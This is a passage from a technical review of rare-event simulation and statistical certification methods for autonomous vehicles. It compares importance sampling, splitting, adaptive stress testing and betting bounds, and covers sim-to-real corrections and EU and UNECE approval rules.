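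The simulated car lacked the radar that most vehicles equipped with OpenPilot have, so a real one might have avoided some of these crashes. The test also left out OpenPilot's driver monitoring. But some of the failures justify testing the whole system. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software did not allow for this uncertainty and accelerated into the other car. A test of either component alone would have missed the fault.

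Engineers in industry already use methods of this kind. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing, they consider the large number of variables a key limitation.

### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting uses hard thresholds and moves its samples by trial and error, which can be slow when failures occupy an awkwardly shaped region. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the thresholds with a gradual penalty on safe runs. If f is the safety score and a run fails at or below γ, the density at stage k is proportional to

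μ_n × exp(−β_k × max(f − γ, 0)).

The sampling distribution is the nominal distribution at β₀ = 0 and approaches the distribution of failures as β_k grows. A Markov chain moves the samples from stage to stage, using the slope of f to find more dangerous cases. The estimate of P is the product of the ratios between neighbouring stages, which bridge sampling calculates from the overlap of their samples. Normalizing flows increase this overlap by mapping every stage to nearly the same Gaussian.

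Sinha and colleagues proved that, for large N, the mean squared relative error is at most 2KD/N. K is the number of stages, N is the number of samples per stage, and D measures how poorly neighbouring stages overlap, with a value of 1 when they are identical. With five stages, D = 2 and 1,000 samples per stage, the typical error is at most about 14%. The proof assumes that the Markov chains have mixed well, meaning that they have run long enough for their starting points to no longer affect the samples. A tester can't be sure of this for a black-box system with a region of failures that the chains haven't found.

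The tests did not include a road-driving system. In a rocket-landing simulation with 100 wind variables and a failure probability of 2.3×10⁻⁵, the method's typical error was 10%, compared with 18% for splitting and 105% for plain sampling. In a car-racing game where 24 variables shaped the track, the errors for two driving programs were 48% and 35%. Each method was limited to between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator calls.

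Another test used a controller for a toy car that has to climb a hill. Formal verification had proved that the controller reaches its target score whenever the car starts at rest from a permitted position. When the car started with a small random speed instead, the controller failed in 1.6×10⁻⁵ of runs.

### Proposals that depend on the state

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer again sample a random disturbance at every time step. A neural network takes the current state as input and outputs the mean and spread of the next disturbance. Before training, its output approximates the nominal distribution. The method then uses a Markov chain to draw approximate samples of failing runs, adjusts the network to make those runs more likely, and repeats. As in neural bridge sampling, it replaces the sharp line between pass and fail with a smooth curve, because otherwise almost no early run would count.

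The network learns to apply large disturbances only when they matter. In a simulation of an F-16 that must pull up to avoid hitting the ground, the network increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up. This delays the manoeuvre and causes more crashes.

Each method had 50,000 runs per trial, and the table gives the average size of the error over ten trials:

| System | Steps | Disturbance values per run | P | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
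|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 20 | 2.0×10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 100 | 500 | 5.9×10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 40 | 40 | 2.2×10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 200 | 1,200 | 6.6×10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

In the crosswalk test, the disturbances are the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian. Plain sampling would need about 1.3 million runs for an average error of 9%, more than 20 times the 50,000 that importance sampling used, including training. The true errors may be slightly smaller than the measured ones, because the reference values are estimates from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs contain only about 196 failures, so the reference value is uncertain by 7%.

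Ten trials are still weak evidence for a certificate. If a method went badly wrong in one campaign out of twenty, there would be a 60% chance that none of the ten trials showed it. The proposals are Gaussian, so the weights have no upper limit, and the researchers give no confidence bound.

Importance sampling does not always reduce the number of samples this much, even with fewer steps. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, tested an automated car while one vehicle cut in ahead and another followed close behind, with random traffic movements at each of 15 steps. They estimated a crash probability of about 2×10⁻⁵. For a relative error of 20%, their method needed 179,000 samples, while plain sampling needed 431,000, about 2.4 times as many. A version of Deep-PrAE, which assumes that danger increases in a known direction, needed 32,000 but overestimated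 the probability about fivefold.

### A commercial truck

The systems in these tests were mostly research models. In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues, from Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics, reported tests of a commercial driving system in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a highway scenario in which another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck. At every step they added a Gaussian error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors grew with distance, and at 50 metres their standard deviation along the road was 2 metres. Warner and colleagues chose this distribution as an upper limit on the errors a sensor may make and still meet its requirements, and did not measure the errors on a real sensor.

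With this noise, the simple Intelligent Driver Model collided in 40.1% of runs. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs. The team then tried two methods to search for collisions.

In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning agent chooses the error at each step and receives the logarithm of that error's nominal density as a reward. A run that ends without a collision loses 5,000 points plus 1,000 times the smallest distance between the vehicles. The logarithms sum to the log density of the whole sequence of errors, so the most likely sequence that causes a collision gets the highest possible score.

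*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method's first use, on a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The near-collisions found by the method contributed to the case for certifying that system, but they did not measure how often it would fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, and the search found failures caused by this weakness.

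Diffusion-based failure sampling aims for variety instead of a single most likely failure. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that many image generators use, to turn random noise into sequences of disturbances. The training goes as follows:

1. Simulate a batch of runs under the nominal distribution and record how close each came to failing.
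2. Train the model to generate a sequence of disturbances for any requested degree of danger.
3. Request more dangerous sequences than before, simulate them, and set a new danger threshold so that a fixed share of them, such as the worst 30%, passes it.
4. Retrain the model on the runs that are dangerous enough, and repeat until the threshold reaches actual failure.

On a version of the F-16 problem, the model's failures resembled 98% of the reference failures from plain sampling, while failures from adaptive stress testing resembled 0.2%.

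On the truck, both methods trained on 1,000 runs and then had 300 test runs:

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log density of a collision run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | No collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The figures of 94.6% and 3.1% measure how often a run fails when an algorithm chooses the errors to make it fail, so neither is an estimate of the truck's failure probability. The algorithm's settings alone can change the rate. In 300-run trials of adaptive stress testing with the truck's software unchanged, changing only the fixed penalty for a run without a collision moved the rate between 45% and 96%, and changing only the learning rate could reduce it to 3%.

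To estimate P from such runs, the tester would have to weight each one. This would probably work badly for adaptive stress testing, because its collisions have an average log density about 1,380 lower than those from diffusion-based sampling. That is a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰ in density, though some of the gap may come from runs of different lengths. Warner and colleagues also found that the collisions from adaptive stress testing all followed a similar pattern and included sideways errors that were not needed to cause them.

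The collisions are still useful to engineers. Diffusion-based sampling found nine. In four, avoiding the crash would have required the truck to brake harder than 7 m/s², which it could not do. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

Only the plain runs support a certificate. By the 3/N rule, 2,000 runs without a collision show with 95% confidence that P is at most about 0.15% for this scenario and noise. The collisions found by the two searches prove that collisions are possible, but they don't change that bound.

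### What a finite-sample bound would need

| Study | When the simulator draws the randomness | Result for P | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Kelly and colleagues | Once per run | 2.0×10⁻⁵ and 5.9×10⁻⁵ | Unbiased, with a standard error for large samples |
| Norden and colleagues | Once per run | About 10⁻⁴ | Unbiased, with approximate intervals |
| Sinha and colleagues | Once per run | 2.3×10⁻⁵ for a rocket | Error formula for large samples and well-mixed chains |
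| Innes and Ramamoorthy | Every step | 5.0×10⁻¹⁵ | Unbiased, with a standard error |
| Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer | Every step | 2×10⁻⁵ to 7×10⁻⁵ | Unbiased, with errors measured over ten trials |
| Arief, Cen and colleagues | Every step | About 2×10⁻⁵ | Unbiased, with a measured relative error |
| Warner and colleagues, both searches | Every step | None | Examples of failure |
| Warner and colleagues, plain runs | Every step | At most 0.15% | Finite-sample bound at 95% confidence |

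None of the weighted estimates has a finite-sample bound. For splitting, a tester could in principle get one by repeating the whole procedure, because each repetition gives an independent, unbiased estimate between 0 and 1. But Norden and colleagues made only seven repetitions in their comparison with plain sampling, so Hoeffding's inequality would add a margin of 0.46 to an estimate of 0.0001.

For importance sampling, the remedy is to apply the defensive mixture to whole runs. The tester tosses the biased coin once, before the run starts. With probability α, every disturbance in that run comes from the learned surrogate, and otherwise every disturbance comes from the nominal distribution. If μ_n(τ) and μ_s(τ) are the products of the step densities along the run τ, the weight is

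w(τ) = μ_n(τ) / [α μ_s(τ) + (1−α) μ_n(τ)] ≤ 1/(1−α).

With α = 0.5, a run whose nominal density is 14,000 times its surrogate density now has a weight just under 2. The weight cannot exceed 2, whether the run has one step or 100. The bound that Dietrich and colleagues proved for initial conditions therefore applies unchanged, as do the betting bounds.

The tester must be able to compute the surrogate density of every run, including those drawn from the nominal distribution. This is easy for the state-dependent proposals of Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, where each step is drawn from a Gaussian with a known mean and spread. It is harder for a diffusion model, which produces a sequence through many random steps and does not directly provide that sequence's density.

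Bounded weights make the certificate valid but don't remove the need for many runs. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million still takes about 3 million runs without a failure under plain sampling, and more with the mixture. The truck's 2,000 plain runs took 26 hours on a cloud machine that costs $1.20 an hour. At that speed, 3 million runs would take four and a half years on one machine or 16 days on a hundred, and would cost about $47,000. Certifying a rate of one in 10,000 would cost about $470. For this one scenario, plain sampling seems affordable if the truck does fail that rarely under the assumed noise.

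## What a simulated bound says about driving on the road

The truck's certificate of 0.15% applies to one simulated scenario with an assumed sensor error. DNV lists three conditions for applying such a bound to real operation: the simulator must reflect the real system well enough, the nominal distribution must be appropriate, and the statistical conditions must hold. The tester can ensure the third through test design. The first two are claims about the real world, and more simulated runs cannot confirm them. If the tester can put an upper limit on how wrong they are, the tester can correct the bound.

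### Correcting for the wrong distribution or simulator

Suppose simulation bounds the probability of failure under μ_n by B, for instance 0.001, but real starts do not follow μ_n. The total variation distance τ between μ_n and the real distribution is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of starts. The failing starts are one such set, so their real probability is at most B + τ. If τ is 0.01, the bound becomes 0.011, and further simulation could lower it only to 0.010.

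Limiting the ratio of the densities is more useful for rare failures. If no start is more than c times as likely in reality as under μ_n, the real failure probability is at most cB. With c = 2, the bound only doubles, even though τ can be as large as 0.5.

The simulator may also pass starts that would fail in reality. If those starts have a nominal probability of η, the tester has to add η to the bound. In the cruise-control test, the simple model with strong brakes passed every start in the candidate set, but 0.845% of them failed with weaker brakes, so its η relative to the weaker-brake model is 0.00845. The opposite error, failing a start that is really safe, only makes the bound more cautious.

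| Error | Corrected bound | Example with B = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Real starts differ by total variation τ | B + τ | 0.011 for τ = 0.01 |
| Real density at most c times the nominal one | cB | 0.003 for c = 3 |
| Simulator passes real failures of nominal probability η | B + η | 0.003 for η = 0.002 |
| Both of the last two | c(B + η) | 0.009 |

Without assumptions about where the simulator goes wrong, engineers need about 3,000 real runs in which the simulator misses no failure to show that η is at most 0.001 at 95% confidence. If the real controller passed all those runs, they would be enough to certify it directly. Simulation therefore saves real tests only if engineers have some other reason to trust it, such as well-understood physics.

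Small errors can also add up in a random simulator. If the simulated distribution of the next state differs from the real one by 0.001 in total variation at each step, the distributions of whole runs can differ by almost 0.1 after 100 steps. That difference is too large for a bound of 0.001 on the simulated failure probability to be useful on the road.

### Where traffic data are thinnest

The importance sampling described here needs a formula for how likely each traffic situation is, because every weight contains the nominal density at the sampled start. Plain sampling doesn't need one, since it can replay recorded situations. Most of the failing runs start in situations that ordinary traffic rarely reaches, so the estimate depends on the density where there are few recordings to check it. In the gap example, if very short gaps are three times as common on the road as μ_n assumes, P is three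 times as large, but the simulated runs would look the same.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,701 recorded cut-ins to build the nominal distribution for its cut-in test. A failure region with a real probability of one in 1,000 would contain about 12 of these recordings, and one with a probability of one in 100,000 would probably contain none. Even if the recordings are independent, finding none in a given region shows only that its probability is at most 0.026% at 95% confidence, so any smaller figure comes from the shape of the fitted distribution.

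That shape can matter a lot. The Delft tests used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s² for the leading car's acceleration. Suppose a controller fails only when the leader brakes harder than 6 m/s². The normal distribution gives this a probability of 3.2×10⁻⁵. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation has heavier tails and gives 0.0018, 56 times as much. With a perfect surrogate and α = 0.5, a million weighted runs under the normal distribution would typically certify a bound of 4.9×10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence. If the t distribution is the right one, the true failure probability is 36 times that bound.

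When better traffic data become available, the tester can reuse the old runs by recalculating their weights with the new density, because whether a run failed doesn't depend on μ_n. If the new density is at most c times the old one, no new weight exceeds c/(1−α), and the confidence bound is valid with that limit. The tester must not choose the new density by looking at which runs failed.

### From failures per encounter to failures per mile

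Each simulated run represents one encounter, such as a leading car braking hard, so the rate per mile is

failures per mile = encounters per mile × P.

Suppose recordings show 100 such encounters in 10,000 miles, and the bound on P is 0.001. The bound on the failure rate is then about 10⁻⁵ per mile, or one failure in 100,000 miles. But the encounter rate is also uncertain. If encounters occur independently, its 95% upper bound is 118 in 10,000 miles, which raises the bound on the failure rate to 1.2×10⁻⁵ per mile. Since either the bound on P or the bound on the encounter rate could be wrong, the combined confidence is only 90%.

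Liu and colleagues put the crash rate of human drivers in Michigan at 3.0×10⁻⁶ per mile, counting all types of crash. With one encounter per 100 miles, this type of encounter alone would exceed that rate if P were above 0.0003. A full comparison would add up the crash rates for every type of encounter.

This calculation requires a nominal distribution that describes the encounters being counted, which a uniform distribution does not do. Nobody can count how many uniformly distributed starts occur per mile. In the cruise-control test, doubling the candidate set's volume by adding long, safe gaps would halve P without changing the car or the road.

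Recordings of human drivers may also be the wrong source of starting conditions, because a cruise controller chooses its own following distance. If it keeps longer gaps than people do, its encounters start from safer conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a car's ability to handle danger from its ability to avoid getting into danger. A test that begins when the leader brakes measures only the ability to handle danger.

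### Bounds computed from real runs

Two methods from 2026 avoid the need for a trustworthy simulator by computing the bound from real runs. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, use simulators only to choose the stakes in a betting bound. Each simulator in a bank predicts the mean and variance of the real results, and those that have predicted better so far get more influence. If the combined prediction has mean m and variance v, the stake against a candidate value μ₀ is

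(m − μ₀) / (v + (m − μ₀)²),

subject to a limit that prevents any one result from taking all the capital.

The guarantee requires independent real runs, each scored between 0 and 1. It holds no matter how inaccurate the simulators are, because any stake within the limit is valid if chosen before the run. Poor predictions only widen the interval. Chen and Weng demonstrate the method on synthetic examples. The method builds on *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), which uses simulators to improve a single estimate but provides no confidence interval.

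Even a good simulator helps little with rare failures. Certifying a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence still takes about 3,000 real runs without a failure. The formula for the stake also works poorly when μ₀ is more than about twice the predicted failure rate, because it gives a stake above the allowed limit. The stake is then set to the limit, and one real failure loses nearly all the capital.

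Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, test a new controller before it operates the real machine. Their method, Dejavu, trains the new controller in simulation but tests it on real runs of an older controller that is known to be safe. For each step of a run, it divides the new controller's probability of choosing the recorded action by the old controller's. The product of these ratios is the run's weight. A betting bound on the weighted costs then gives an upper limit on the new controller's expected cost. The physics cancels out of the weights, so a poor simulator can increase the number of real runs needed but doesn't affect the guarantee.

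The old controller must have some chance of choosing each action that the new one might choose, so the method would not work if the old controller were deterministic. The proof also assumes independent runs, unchanging physics and a known limit on the weights. A defensive mixture would guarantee such a limit, but the new, untested controller would have to drive some of the real runs. Tangri and Calliess instead clip weights above about 2.7, which can make the cost estimate too low.

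They measure this effect by the average weight left after clipping, which would be 1 if clipping changed nothing. Their formula for the largest possible underestimate gives the last column below, if that average is the same at every step:

| Test | Cost limit | Average weight after clipping | Largest possible underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 5 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Navigation around hazards | 8 | 0.92 | 8 |
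| Crossing an icy grid | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

The actual error may be far smaller, but the assumption behind the guarantee did not hold exactly in any of the three tests. The "real" machines were simulators with altered settings, and none of the tests involved driving.

Dejavu allows at most a 10% chance of ever deploying an unsafe controller, however many it tests. The initial controller accounts for 2.5 percentage points of this limit, and all later ones together account for 7.5. Tangri and Calliess report that Dejavu met its safety guarantee in all three tests, each repeated 20 times, and earned more reward than the other safe methods. Twenty repetitions are too few to confirm a 10% limit, since even 20 without a violation would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 14% on the chance of one.

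### A driving test and a simulated town

Liu and colleagues test a complete driving system in two parts. The first, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test for people and covers 14 tasks, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For each task, the testers choose cases of low, medium and high risk, leave out collisions that no driver could avoid, and run each case three times. The system fails a task if it has a single collision.

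They applied it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which passed 6 of the 14 tasks in simulation:

| Task | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Oncoming car in the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |

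These percentages do not estimate failure probabilities on the road, because the testers chose more high-risk cases. The test's confidence level relies on the assumption that a system that passes one case will also pass similar ones. In the cut-in test, Liu and colleagues set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Without that assumption, even 36 clean runs drawn at random from real cut-ins would show only that P is at most 8%.

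In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt such assumptions. They tested eight open autopilots and found that, for most of them, passing a difficult case did not imply passing easier ones. They conclude that strong enough guarantees are impossible under the current state of the art. That seems too broad, because a bound based on random sampling doesn't need an autopilot to behave consistently from one case to the next. But their finding is a serious objection to certificates that infer success in many cases from success in a few.

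The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates crashes per mile directly by simulating whole laps through traffic. At dangerous moments, the program identifies the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes that vehicle's risky manoeuvres more frequent. It corrects for this with a weight multiplied along the run. After about 3,500 laps, the estimate for Autoware.Universe was 3.01×10⁻³ crashes per mile, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The estimate is unbiased but lacks the finite-sample bound that a defensive mixture over whole runs would provide.

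The traffic model is the main assumption. Driving recordings contain too few crashes to show how people cause them, so Liu and colleagues make simulated drivers sometimes overlook a neighbouring vehicle. They adjust how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembles official statistics. The resulting human crash rate is 2.93×10⁻⁶ per mile, close to the recorded 3.00×10⁻⁶. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than correctly predicting data not used in the adjustment. A model can also match the number of human crashes and still misrepresent situations that people handle easily but an automated system does not.

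Liu and colleagues also gave the driving system the exact positions of other vehicles, bypassing its perception software. The estimate therefore excludes crashes that happen because the system fails to detect something. They name unrealistic sensor data and human behaviour as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

Liu and colleagues then tried both parts on a closed track. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten of its cases, which involved a dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing the road. A real car running Autoware.Universe drove among virtual vehicles and crashed in several ways, as the software had in simulation. They describe these trials as a demonstration that the method works on a track. Ten passes would be compatible with a failure probability of 26%, even if the cases had been random.

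### What standards and vehicle rules ask for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A note in the regulation gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* that this limit is only an example. The manufacturer must define its own criterion and may use any qualitative or quantitative measure it can justify. A probability bound from simulation could support an application, but the regulation doesn't require one.

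Converting a simulated bound into deaths per hour requires the driving speed and the share of failures that are fatal. At 30 miles per hour, the earlier rate of 10⁻⁵ failures per mile is 3×10⁻⁴ per hour. If every failure is a crash, at most one crash in 3,000 could be fatal for the rate to meet the indicative limit. The tester would therefore need evidence about how severe crashes are as well as how often they happen. Showing that the limit is met through road driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death.

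A UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of them, UN Regulation 185, is still in the six-month objection period set out in a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. It fails if more than a fifth of the parties object.

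According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The summary in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for a parallel global regulation, mentions virtual, track and road testing, a safety case and monitoring after deployment, but no maximum failure probability. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. A simulated bound fits well as part of that evidence if the manufacturer states the assumptions behind the bound. DNV similarly argues that conditional evidence is valuable when others can examine and challenge the conditions.

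The rules deal more with whether the simulator is credible. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, explains that authorities would assess simulation evidence and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. A June 2026 amendment proposed at UNECE would require manufacturers to document each simulator's purpose and identify its limitations.

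In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on ISO/PAS 34506, a standard for judging virtual test environments. The standard covers how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use it to support an application under Regulation 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. A simulator that meets the standard may still pass some starts that would fail on the road, so a tester who wants a bound that holds on the road needs a justified value for η.
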